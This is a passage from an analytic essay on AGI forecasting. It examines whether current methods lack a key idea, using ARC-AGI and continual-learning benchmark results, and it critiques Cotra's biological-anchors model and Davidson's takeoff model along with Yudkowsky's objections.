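Suppose a new method gets down to 6 per cent with the original compute. The old method would need $5^{10}$, or about ten million, times more compute to match it. If the new method reaches 5.1 per cent instead, the factor is $50^{10}$, or about $10^{17}$. If it reaches 4 per cent, the old method cannot match it with any amount of compute. Small improvements in the new method's result can therefore raise its compute equivalent by many orders of magnitude or leave it undefined.

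Gundlach and colleagues note that $f(C)$ can be undefined when a method reaches a plateau, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn that early vision networks might need arbitrary amounts of compute to match recent ones. For example, a single-layer perceptron can't compute "exclusive or" with any amount of compute. Adding a second layer of units solves the problem and takes almost no compute to run, but its compute-equivalent gain for that task is undefined.

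Published estimates leave such cases out or assign them some large finite number, so the historical rate measures only how quickly people reduced the compute needed for things that were already possible. Anyone who forecasts that AGI will arrive at $10^{35}$ FLOP of effective compute, measured in terms of 2020 methods, assumes that those methods would produce AGI with $10^{35}$ FLOP. If they would level off before reaching AGI, effective compute could pass $10^{35}$ FLOP on schedule and AGI would still require a new idea.

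## Testing the claim that current methods still lack an idea

People who think current methods lack an idea usually expect language models to plateau in this way, short of human ability. They may be right, but they usually claim that "scale is not enough", which no result could refute. The claim looks right if a larger model fails, and if one succeeds, its developers will have changed something besides its size, which believers can call the missing idea.

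To be falsifiable, the claim that current methods still lack an idea must specify an ability those methods lack, a test for that ability, which systems count as mere scaling, how much compute they may use, and a deadline. Published versions of the claim rarely include all five.

### Where the experts disagree

Sarma and colleagues call this "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". They split it into two questions: whether models will keep improving as compute grows, and whether those improvements lead to general intelligence. Both sides expect scores on familiar tests to keep rising, so those scores can't settle the second question.

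People who expect current methods to suffice point out that performance has improved predictably with compute over several orders of magnitude, and they see no reason in principle for this to stop at any particular size. Doubters point to failures on unfamiliar problems and inconsistent reasoning over many steps. They add that developers may run out of good public text between 2026 and 2032. Neither side has to concede much, because a failure on an unfamiliar problem may be a permanent limit or something the next model will fix. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

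Amodei is their example of someone who expects scaling to work. In October 2024 he wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026". In January 2026 he predicted that within one to two years, models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields. The second prediction sets a deadline of January 2028 and a rough level of ability, but people could still disagree about whether a given model had reached that level.

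LeCun has argued since 2022 that models which produce text one piece at a time cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack an internal model of how the world works, have no grounding in the senses and cannot plan. His proposed replacement, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, learns by predicting an abstract summary of what it will observe instead of every detail. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. The early part of that range overlaps with the late 2020s and early 2030s, when believers in scaling expect AGI. Two people can therefore disagree about whether an idea is missing and still give similar dates, if the one who thinks it is missing expects somebody to find it soon.

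Current systems might also find the missing idea themselves. Amodei expects models that are good at coding and research to help produce the next generation, so present methods could lead to AGI even if AGI needs a different design. Some doubters think current systems can't make the conceptual leaps that a new design would need. Forecasters should assess that claim separately from the claim that current methods can't become AGI, because evidence that language models have a ceiling is of little use in judging whether they can do useful research below it.

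In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) think that progress could continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, but that current methods might equally reach their natural limits by then.

Many surveys ask for dates, which are only indirect evidence of whether an idea is missing. In the large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey conducted one year before. The median for full automation of labour was 2116. Somebody who answers 2116 may think that an important idea is missing, or may expect companies to be slow to adopt what works. Asking about the same definition in different ways can also shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. A survey can ask directly whether current methods will suffice, but then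 each respondent has to decide what "current methods" includes.

### Choosing a test

A poorly chosen test can make the claim seem proved. In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) plotted scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, against training compute. He treated a score of 90 per cent as a stand-in for AGI and fitted an S-shaped curve that levels off near 95 per cent. He concluded from the flattening that scale alone is no longer the path to AGI.

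Any score out of 100 has to flatten as it approaches the top, whatever happens to the ability it measures. Shukla also anchored his curve to only two models and chose a shape that guarantees a plateau. A bigger problem is that his curve reaches 90 per cent at about $10^{25}$ FLOP, roughly the training compute he gives for Claude 4.1, a model that already existed. If 90 per cent on MMLU-Pro represented AGI, his chart would show scaling reaching it, and if it doesn't, the flattening is not evidence about AGI.

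Sarma and colleagues suggest watching training runs that cost $10 billion or more, to see whether models improve on unfamiliar problems, on questions of cause and effect, and on long tasks with many steps. They don't set a pass mark, and they concede that nobody has worked out how to design tests that distinguish real generalisation from clever use of familiar patterns.

The most serious such test is the ARC-AGI series, which François Chollet designed. He and Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it. In 2024 ARC Prize launched a million-dollar competition with the stated purpose of testing whether AGI needs new ideas. The puzzles require almost no knowledge, so a model can't solve them just by having read a great deal.

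### Three tests and their scores

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 (2019) shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds. ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) keeps the format but combines several rules, and people take about five minutes. ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) consists of small games with no instructions, so the player has to discover by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning.

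| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| | 2020 | Competition winner, brute-force search | about 20% |
| | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| | 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% |
| | 2024 | o1-preview, an early reasoning model | 18% |
| | 2024 | Best competition entry | 55.5% |
| | December 2024 | o3, preview version | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the compute |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | Best score at the time | 3.0% |
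| | 2025 | Competition winner, a small model | 24% |
| | July 2026 | Best score at the time | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at release | 0.50% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, or 99.9% with OpenAI's own context management |

Competition entries faced a separate set of puzzles, so small differences between them and the other rows mean little.

Scores rose faster on each new test. Models made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 for five years, on ARC-AGI-2 for little more than one, and on ARC-AGI-3 for about six months. Claims about what models cannot do have gone out of date just as quickly. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, reported that language models scored over 90 per cent on many tests of knowledge but below 20 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and cited this as evidence that broad knowledge and flexible reasoning are independent challenges.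 The claim was well formed because it named an ability and a test for it. Four months later, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 92.5 per cent.

### A new idea, or compute in a new place

The jump on ARC-AGI-1 came with reasoning models. An ordinary language model of 2023 started its answer at once, whereas a reasoning model first writes out a long chain of intermediate steps, trying different approaches and checking them, which takes much more compute per question. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) calls reasoning at run time "the key innovation" and argues that models without it can only recombine patterns from their training data. It adds that the latest models without it still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, more than six years after the test appeared.

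The earlier record supports this. By the estimate of Genewein and colleagues, compute for the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year, or about 250-fold in the four years between GPT-3 and GPT-4o. That is 2.4 orders of magnitude, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* records a gain of only five percentage points over the period. If each further five points had cost another 2.4 orders of magnitude, matching o3's 75.7 per cent by training alone would have taken

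$$\frac{75.7-5}{5} \times 2.4 \approx 34$$

orders of magnitude more compute. This figure is extremely fragile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14 per cent in the same year, and if its training compute was similar to GPT-4o's, the same calculation gives fewer than 11 orders of magnitude. But even 11 is far more than anybody could buy, so on either figure larger models of the old kind were not a practical way to pass the test.

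Small systems with better methods also beat large ones. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best competition score rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent that year. One of the main techniques was test-time training, in which a program briefly retrains itself on the few examples in each puzzle before answering. The 2025 winner used the same technique on a model with only four billion parameters and scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, eight times the best score that May.

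One argument for the other reading is that the idea behind o1 came well before it. Researchers discovered in 2022 that language models answer better when prompted to work step by step. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, this began as outside research on GPT-3, and OpenAI later developed it into o1. The first public version, o1-preview, already had the idea that supposedly made the difference, but it scored only 18 per cent in ARC Prize's 2024 results. That was four points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model. The progress from o1-preview to o3 looks more like development and scaling than another discovery.

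Extra run-time compute helped. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, notes that o3 cost $6,677 to run on 400 public puzzles, about $17 each, and scored 82.8 per cent. With about 172 times the compute, which would have cost about $1.15 million at the same rate, it scored 91.5 per cent. On the harder set in the table, the same increase cut the share of failed puzzles roughly in half, from 24.3 to 12.5 per cent. That gain is much smaller than the difference between GPT-4o and the cheaper o3 run. Extra run-time compute can't explain that difference unless the initial increase in compute helped far more than the later 172-fold increase.

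A third explanation is that developers prepared their models for the test. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and later released a different version. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could go much further, by having a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two tests, whether or not anybody intended it. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, when given grids of numbers, correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt didn't mention the test or its colour code. This shows that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training, but not how much of its score came from them.

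On balance, the record supports the people who said in 2023 that training larger models alone would not pass ARC-AGI-1. It gives much less support to anyone who concluded that success was therefore far away. The missing technique was already in the research literature, ran on existing chips, and needed about two years of development. As with the 1989 digit reader, whether the old method passed depends on how broadly one defines it, since reasoning models are still neural networks that predict the next piece of text.

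### The games of ARC-AGI-3

In January 2026, two months before the third test came out, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) said that success on it would require new capabilities: exploration, planning, memory, goal acquisition and alignment. The designers made the hidden games different from the public ones to reduce the effect of preparation. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person solves them all.

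The score measures how efficiently a player learns. If a person needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the system needs $a$, the system earns

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level, with a small bonus available for beating the person. A system that needs twice as many actions as a person earns 25 per cent, and one that needs five times as many earns 4 per cent, after which the testers stop it. Later levels count for more than early ones.

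Squaring makes progress look more sudden than it is, because a system that finishes the same levels with a fifth of the actions scores 25 times higher. Sarma and colleagues cite a similar finding about language models, whose abilities can seem to appear suddenly but often prove to have improved smoothly when researchers score them on a gradual scale. But squaring can't explain most of the rise on ARC-AGI-3. Since a level finished at the limit still earns about 4 per cent, Claude Opus 4.6's total of 0.50 per cent means that it finished at most about an eighth of the levels, counted by weight.

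The harness, the software that connects a model to a test, can greatly affect the model's score. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that on one game Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent with no harness and 97.1 per cent with one that researchers had built after studying some of the public games. On another game it scored 0 per cent with or without the harness. The ARC Prize Foundation concluded that scores achieved with such harnesses mostly measure the intelligence of the people who build them, and it excluded them from its official results. It also predicted that AI companies would build the most general ideas from harness research into their own products.

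That prediction came true within months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's general-purpose features for preserving the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compressing long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
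|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

These figures don't fit the view that more run-time compute was all it took. The Provider Adapter runs scored higher and cost less. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra with the adapter and its reasoning turned off beat Astra at maximum effort without the adapter by 34 points. Astra apparently did best when it could keep what it had already worked out. (It is unclear why no reasoning beat low reasoning on the Standard harness, so small patterns in the table deserve little trust.)

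Most of Astra's improvement over an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came from changes in the model rather than from the adapter. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent. Without knowing how OpenAI built Astra, an outsider can't say how much of the model's improvement came from scale, better training or a new idea.

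The result also refuted ARC Prize's prediction that even AI systems able to finish the games would need many more actions than people. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels, so it learned from less experience than people did. But the score does not count computation between actions, and Astra used a lot of it. Its best run cost an average of about $340 a game across the 55 games in the set, while human players received about $13 for each game they attempted.

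ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It said at launch that a top score would not prove AGI, and it points out that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the real world. That position is reasonable, but it implies that failing the test in March was never strong evidence that current methods lack an idea, since passing it doesn't show that they suffice.

### Learning from experience

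Astra's dependence on the adapter points to continual learning, the ability that many people now say current methods lack. A person who starts a job learns from each week's work and is far more useful after a year. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release. The model can use the information in its current conversation, including notes from earlier work, but the next conversation starts from the same weights.

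Research in 1989 showed that training a neural network on something new can overwrite what it already knows, so updating the weights after each task is not an easy remedy. Developers have mostly avoided this problem by leaving the weights unchanged and giving the model a memory instead, such as a full record of past work, a notebook, or a searchable store of facts.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures learning separately from ability. In one of its six subjects, a system answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and inconsistent units. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries for each question and scores higher the fewer it uses. A system that remembers what it found for the first few questions should need fewer queries for later ones. The tables change halfway through, making some of what the system has learned wrong.

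Asawa and colleagues ran each system twice, once with its memory and once starting afresh on every question. They measured the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{memory}} - r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

Here $r$ is the average reward and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. A system that scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of $0.15/0.60$, or 25 per cent. This measure stops a strong model from looking like a good learner just because it was already good at the task.

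| Model, with its full history in view | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | $49.60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | $7.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | $15.20 |

Sonnet's 25.4 per cent was the best result of any system. Special memory software did not help much. One such system, Mem0, did about as well as the plain record of past work when both used GPT-5.4, and another, ACE, gained only 8.6 per cent at more than three times the cost. Systems often persisted in early mistakes even after feedback had shown the mistakes.

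The most interesting comparisons for the question of scale are between models from the same company. Opus costs more to run than Sonnet, and Gemini Pro costs more than Gemini Flash, yet in both pairs the cheaper model gained more from experience. The margins of error overlap for the Claude models but not for the Gemini ones. Two pairs are too few to establish a rule, and price is only a rough guide to size, but the result gives some support to the view that continual learning won't come from scale alone.

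The 25.4 per cent figure does not show how the models compare with a person, because Asawa and colleagues give no human score. Even the best possible learner would fall short of 100 per cent, because it would have to explore before it knew anything. They also left out methods that update a model's weights, which are the most obvious candidates for the missing idea. The models they tested predate Astra, whose ability to keep its reasoning between turns made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3.

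The CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) tests newer models but isolates learning less well. It contains 120 professional assignments of five levels each. An agent has to pass each level to unlock the next, and later levels build on earlier work. In one assignment, an engineer's agent compares two versions of a processor design, diagnoses a fault, repairs it, checks its security and writes a notice for customers. With one chance to revise after feedback, the best system, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the levels and finished 23.3 per cent of the assignments.

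These low numbers don't show that the system failed to learn. Without the chance to revise, it finished 20 per cent of the assignments. A system that learned nothing at all but had a 72.5 per cent chance of passing each level would do equally well, since

$$0.725^5 \approx 0.20$$

The marking is also strict, because an agent fails a level if it misses any one of the requirements, which average about 27 per level. The CLE Team acknowledges that measuring what agents learn from one assignment to the next would take a separate comparison in which the testers wipe the agent's memory before each assignment. Asawa and colleagues did essentially this for each question.

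Continual learning would matter most to a forecast if it improved AI research. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes a test of this in which an agent works through a series of machine-learning projects. In each project, the agent forms hypotheses, writes and runs code, and picks a final solution within a fixed budget. The test measures whether experience from earlier projects changes where the agent starts, what it tries and how well it does.

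Someone who believes that current methods lack continual learning could use such a test to make a falsifiable claim. They could claim, for example, that no language model with fixed weights will reach a gain of 50 per cent on *Continual Learning Bench* by the end of 2029, even with a thousand times the effective compute of 2026. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so a thousandfold increase by then is plausible. Longer memories, more reasoning at run time and larger training runs would count as scaling, while any method that updates the weights during use would count as a new idea.

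If a model with fixed weights passed, the claim would be false, and its supporters could not call the model's longer memory the missing idea. If only systems that update their weights passed, the claim would have strong support. If nothing passed, a forecaster would learn less, because the pass mark might be too high. Testing people on the same tasks first would show whether a good learner can score 50 per cent.

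## Turning the two answers into a date

A forecaster who has estimated how much compute AGI needs, and how likely it is that an idea is still missing, has to combine the two answers into a date. The best-known attempt is Cotra's report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which estimates when enough compute to train a transformative AI might become available. That is a date for hardware sufficiency, but most readers have taken it as a forecast of the AI itself. Whether they should depends on how the report accounts for ideas that nobody has had yet.

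### Cotra's estimate, step by step

Cotra started from Carlsmith's central estimate of the computation needed to match the brain, $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, and raised it to $10^{16}$ because she thought the designs of 2020 used computation somewhat less efficiently than a brain does. A typical neural network running at that speed would have about $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters, over a thousand times as many as GPT-3.

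To get from running the network to training it, she used the formula

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times N$$

$F$ is the $10^{16}$ FLOP that the network uses for each second of experience, and $N$ is the number of lessons it needs, which rises with the number of parameters. $H$ is the "effective horizon", the seconds of experience in each lesson. A program that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, but one that learns to run a company may get none for years. Cotra called $H$ her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

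Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander, reduces the formula to $H \times 10^{30}$ FLOP. A horizon of one second therefore needs $10^{30}$ FLOP, and a horizon of $10^9$ seconds, about 32 years, needs $10^{39}$. Cotra divided this range into short, medium and long horizons and added three other anchors. The table uses the weights in Alexander's review, with the horizon range split into three equal bands:

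| Anchor | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime: the computation a brain performs while growing up | $10^{24}$, raised to about $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Short horizon: up to about 17 minutes | $10^{30}$ to $10^{33}$ | 20% |
| Medium horizon: up to about 12 days | $10^{33}$ to $10^{36}$ | 30% |
| Genome: as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | about $10^{33}$ | 10% |
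| Long horizon: up to about 32 years | $10^{36}$ to $10^{39}$ | 15% |
| Evolution: the computation of all animal brains in evolutionary history | $10^{41}$ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | higher | 10% |

(Another summary of the report swaps the weights of the short and long horizons.) The lifetime figure needed raising because $10^{24}$ FLOP is only a little more than GPT-3 took to train, and GPT-3 was not transformative. Adding the weights from the lowest figure upwards puts the halfway point in the medium band. This is consistent with Cotra's estimate that Kokotajlo's budget of $10^{35}$ FLOP had a 50 per cent chance of being enough.

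In 2020 a dollar bought about $10^{17}$ FLOP, so $10^{35}$ FLOP would have cost a billion billion dollars. Cotra expected three trends to close the gap. The price of compute would halve every two and a half years. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of about 1 per cent of GDP.

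A simplified version of her sum is easy to do by hand. By 2025 a dollar buys four times as much compute, and algorithms are four times as efficient, so $1 billion pays for

$$10^9 \times (4 \times 10^{17}) \times 4 = 1.6 \times 10^{27} \text{ FLOP of effective compute}$$

After that, spending grows 1.41-fold a year and the other two factors 1.32-fold each, for combined growth of about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, reaching $10^{35}$ takes another 20 years, until 2045. The full model, which limits spending and covers every anchor, gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

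### Where a missing idea enters

Cotra's numbers are for training with the methods of 2020, made steadily more efficient. If those methods could never produce transformative AI, the only obvious place to record that in the model is the last row of the table. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that the 10 per cent in that row covers the possibility that all the anchors seriously underestimate the compute required. That figure doesn't separate methods that need $10^{45}$ FLOP from methods that would fail with any amount of compute.

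The overall forecast depends heavily on that 10 per cent. Suppose a reader raises it to 40 per cent, shrinks the other weights in proportion, leaves the chip forecast unchanged, and assumes that nobody finds the missing idea this century. Every probability in the overall forecast then falls by a third. The chance by 2052 drops from 50 to 33 per cent, the chance by 2100 drops from nearly 80 to about 53 per cent, and the median moves from 2052 to near the end of the century.

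Cotra distinguished steady improvement in algorithms from discoveries that could turn an impossible training run into a feasible one, which she called "breakthrough" progress. But she took her rate of progress mainly from Hernandez and Brown's measurements of image recognition, which cover only steady improvement. She acknowledged this weakness, writing that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post announcing her report, she also described her estimates as "very much in flux".

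One commenter on that post defended the framework as compatible with almost any view. For instance, someone who thinks data is the real obstacle can raise the compute requirement far above its original value, then lower it at the rate they expect data collection to improve. A forecaster could treat a missing idea the same way. This is a reasonable use of the model, but the forecaster has to get the rate of discovery from something other than compute trends.

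### Correcting the growth rate

In February 2026, Alexander returned to the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He judged that a median in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible, and used a 2025 comparison by John Crox to explain the error. By his account, Cotra and Davidson (whose model comes next) put growth in effective compute at 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's later figures gave 10.7-fold. Their biggest mistake was in algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30 per cent a year and Epoch AI put at 200 per cent, or threefold.

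Going from GPT-3's $10^{23}$ FLOP to $10^{35}$ means crossing twelve orders of magnitude, which takes

$$\frac{12}{\log_{10} 3.6} \approx 21.6 \text{ years} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{12}{\log_{10} 10.7} \approx 11.7 \text{ years}$$

Counting from 2020, the date moves from about 2042 to about 2032.

Alexander's figure of 3.6 is probably a mistake. Cotra's rates after 2025 multiply to about 2.5, as shown above. *Takeoff speeds update*, which matches Alexander's description of Crox's comparison, also gives 2.5-fold growth for Davidson's original model, against measured growth of about 12-fold. Alexander also uses 3.6 for the measured growth of physical compute, so he may have taken it from the wrong row. At 2.5-fold a year, the gap takes 30 years to close, which gives 2050, much closer to Cotra's published median than 2042 is. The lower rate also makes her error in the growth rate larger than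 Alexander reported.

Her forecast of spending was fairly accurate. She expected a $1 billion training run in 2025, which is 2.5 times the Epoch AI estimate of $400 million for training GPT-4.5 mentioned in the discussion of *Takeoff speeds update*. She allowed for a fourfold gain from algorithms in five years, but a threefold gain every year compounds to 243-fold, about 60 times her figure.

The threefold rate is disputed, with published estimates ranging from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. If Patel and Han's estimate of 1.57-fold were right, effective compute would grow about 5.7-fold a year and the twelve orders of magnitude would take 16 years. Cotra's pace would still be too slow, but her figure for algorithms would be much closer to correct.

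Alexander had tested the model in 2022 and found it surprisingly stable. He changed the weights, cut the spending limit to a tenth, lowered economic growth, slowed the fall in chip prices and sped up algorithmic progress, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. But some of these changes offset one another, so the result was weaker evidence of stability than it seemed. Algorithms and chip prices together contributed 0.24 orders of magnitude a year before his changes and 0.29 after. Changing algorithmic progress alone would have shown how much the median depended on it. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out a related fault, that the model treated such rates as single fixed values, which made the range of dates too narrow.

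Cotra's forecast can't be checked yet, because she gave even odds by 2052, which is still a quarter of a century away. Alexander compared her median with newer forecasts, including a date of 2030 that comes from putting Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's model. The two forecasts share a structure, so an error in it would affect both.

### Letting AI speed up its own development

In Cotra's model, the pace at which algorithms and chips improve doesn't depend on what AI can already do. Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy adds a feedback loop. AI systems take over some research tasks, which speeds up progress in hardware and software and so lets the next systems take over more. The model also includes the extra investment that useful AI attracts.

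The main quantity in Davidson's model is the gap in effective compute between a system that can do a few tasks and one that can do them all. *Takeoff speeds update* gives his central guess as two orders of magnitude to go from 1 to 20 per cent of tasks, and four more to go from 20 to 100 per cent. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that he expected the second stretch to take about three years. The original model's date for full automation of the economy was around 2040, or 2043 according to that post.

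The update makes two changes. With Epoch AI's growth rates alone, full automation moves to late 2034. The other change replaces the original requirement of $10^{36}$ FLOP of effective compute with a figure based on existing systems. It assumes that the best models of late 2024 used about $10^{27}$ and could automate 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks. If progress from 1 to 20 per cent is even on a logarithmic scale, those models had covered

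$$2 \times \frac{\log 2.5}{\log 20} \approx 0.6$$

of the six orders of magnitude. The remaining 5.4 put full automation at about $2.5 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP, close to the update's own figure of $2 \times 10^{32}$. This change alone gives 2032, and both together give late 2028. Allowing for slower growth in spending and a range of scenarios brings the average to 2030.

Starting from what systems can do is an improvement on starting from nematodes, but the 2.5 per cent is a guess and, according to the update itself, hard to ground in evidence. More importantly, the curve always reaches 100 per cent, so it can't show automation stalling because an idea is missing. Suppose that half of all research tasks need a worker who keeps learning on the job, and that current methods can't provide one. Automation would follow the predicted curve and then stall at 50 per cent, with no sign of the stall in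 the early data.

In the update's central scenario, methods of continual learning are likely to appear by the end of 2028, the same year as full automation of research. But if automated researchers are supposed to discover continual learning, they must be able to become good researchers without it. The scenario could still work if current systems help human researchers discover it first, but then the date depends on how much those systems help with that particular problem.

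The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, bases its forecasts partly on the length of task that AI can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this length by how long the task takes skilled people. METR's "time horizon" is a test result, unlike Cotra's effective horizon, which is an assumption about training. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group guesses that AI will start to seriously speed up its own development once it can handle tasks that take people a few weeks to a few months. Sarma and colleagues say the group's ultimate target is more demanding than most definitions of AGI, because it requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

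Going from tasks of one working day to tasks of one working month, or 20 days, takes 4.3 doublings, and reaching three months takes 5.9. If task length doubled every six months, a round number chosen for illustration, this would take between two and three years. An unsolved conceptual problem could make this estimate wrong in two ways. The trend could flatten, or it could continue on the tests while systems failed at real jobs of the same length. The second would be harder to notice, and Alexander warns that weeks of real work might correspond to a very different number on METR's chart.

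### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in December 2021, in an essay that Astral Codex Ten quotes at length. He first objected to comparing computers with the brain. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because everybody knows that brains and chips use energy differently. He argued that they use computation just as differently, and that people take comparisons of computation seriously only because they know less about how each uses it.

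Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, answered that he would also study power consumption if AI had improved steadily with it and had reached insect-like ability at insect-like levels of power use. This is a good defence of measuring compute, but it gives less support to any particular number taken from the brain. Karnofsky valued the report as one tool among several. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, he called it the most informative forecast he knew but counted its many uncertain assumptions against it.

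The second complaint concerns ideas. Yudkowsky expected the builders of AGI to use "some route that you don't know how to take", so a calculation about making 2020's methods cheaper would not apply. Alexander illustrates this with a Victorian scientist who notices that the moon travels through space and concludes that ships will do so once they are as big as the moon. Ships double in length every 18 years and need about 10.8 doublings from 1858, so the scientist's forecast is 2052. Even an accurate trend in ship length would not show whether anyone had thought of a rocket.

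Cotra's answer is that with enough compute, a crude method such as re-running evolution would eventually work. Each new idea therefore only reduces the compute needed, and the rate of algorithmic progress already includes that reduction. Yudkowsky tested this answer against history. If the compute needed halves every two to three years, methods became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so someone using only 2006 methods should have been able to reproduce anything in deep learning with 50 times as much compute. By the same reasoning, he calculated that methods from before the transformer should have matched GPT-2 with about twice the compute.

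Both implications look badly wrong. In the MIT experiments, the transformer's advantage over an LSTM was about 77-fold for the training runs of 2017. Assuming a threefold yearly gain instead helps the framework, since that compounds to about 14 million-fold over fifteen years. Even that may not be enough for the neural networks of 2006, which were hard to train beyond a few layers. A faster rate fixes the framework only where the old method could match the new one given enough compute.

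Karnofsky thought a dramatically new approach was a distinct possibility by 2040 but saw no reason to expect one confidently. Deep learning had produced most breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and he suspected that earlier fields had changed direction more often because they were making less progress. Yudkowsky thought new paradigms would probably bring AGI sooner. Needing a new paradigm can also delay AGI, if current methods fail and the replacement takes decades to find.

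By February 2026 Alexander thought that Cotra had used the right method but got the wrong number. Progress had remained smooth and measurable, and he saw no shift of the kind Yudkowsky described. The closest was the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, which he considered too small to count. He thought Yudkowsky was right that AGI would come earlier than Cotra said, either because deep learning worked quickly or because something replaced it.

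Critics of this verdict argue that reasoning models were such a shift. Earlier generations of GPT each used about a hundred times the training compute of the one before, while GPT-5 probably used no more than ten times as much as GPT-4. Much of GPT-5's improvement came from a source that Cotra's model did not track. Defenders reply that reasoning at run time gave a one-off gain and soon becomes too expensive to extend much further.

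Results on ARC-AGI-1 give the critics some support. By the rough calculation given earlier, scaling up the older kind of model to match o3 would have taken about 11 to 34 more orders of magnitude of compute. Even the lower figure is nearly as large as the entire gap to be closed in Cotra's model, and one idea made up the difference on this test in about two years. The older models were unusually weak on ARC-AGI-1, so the same idea was surely worth far less elsewhere. Still, an average rate of algorithmic progress can hide large, sudden gains like this one.

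Forecasters also have a statistical reason to treat a missing idea separately. A product of five rough guesses, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, is typically wrong by a factor of about $2^{\sqrt{5}}$, or 4.7, which is small compared with a range of twelve orders of magnitude. But if no amount of compute would be enough without the missing idea, one of the five factors should be infinite, and the product is wrong however accurate the other four are.

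### Putting a date on an insight

People can forecast steady work because they can see how much of it is left. A company building a data centre, for example, knows how many chips it has installed and how many are on order. Researchers looking for a missing idea can't measure how much of the search is left. Backpropagation was already in print in 1970, but no progress report from the time would have shown how close researchers were to training multi-layer networks.

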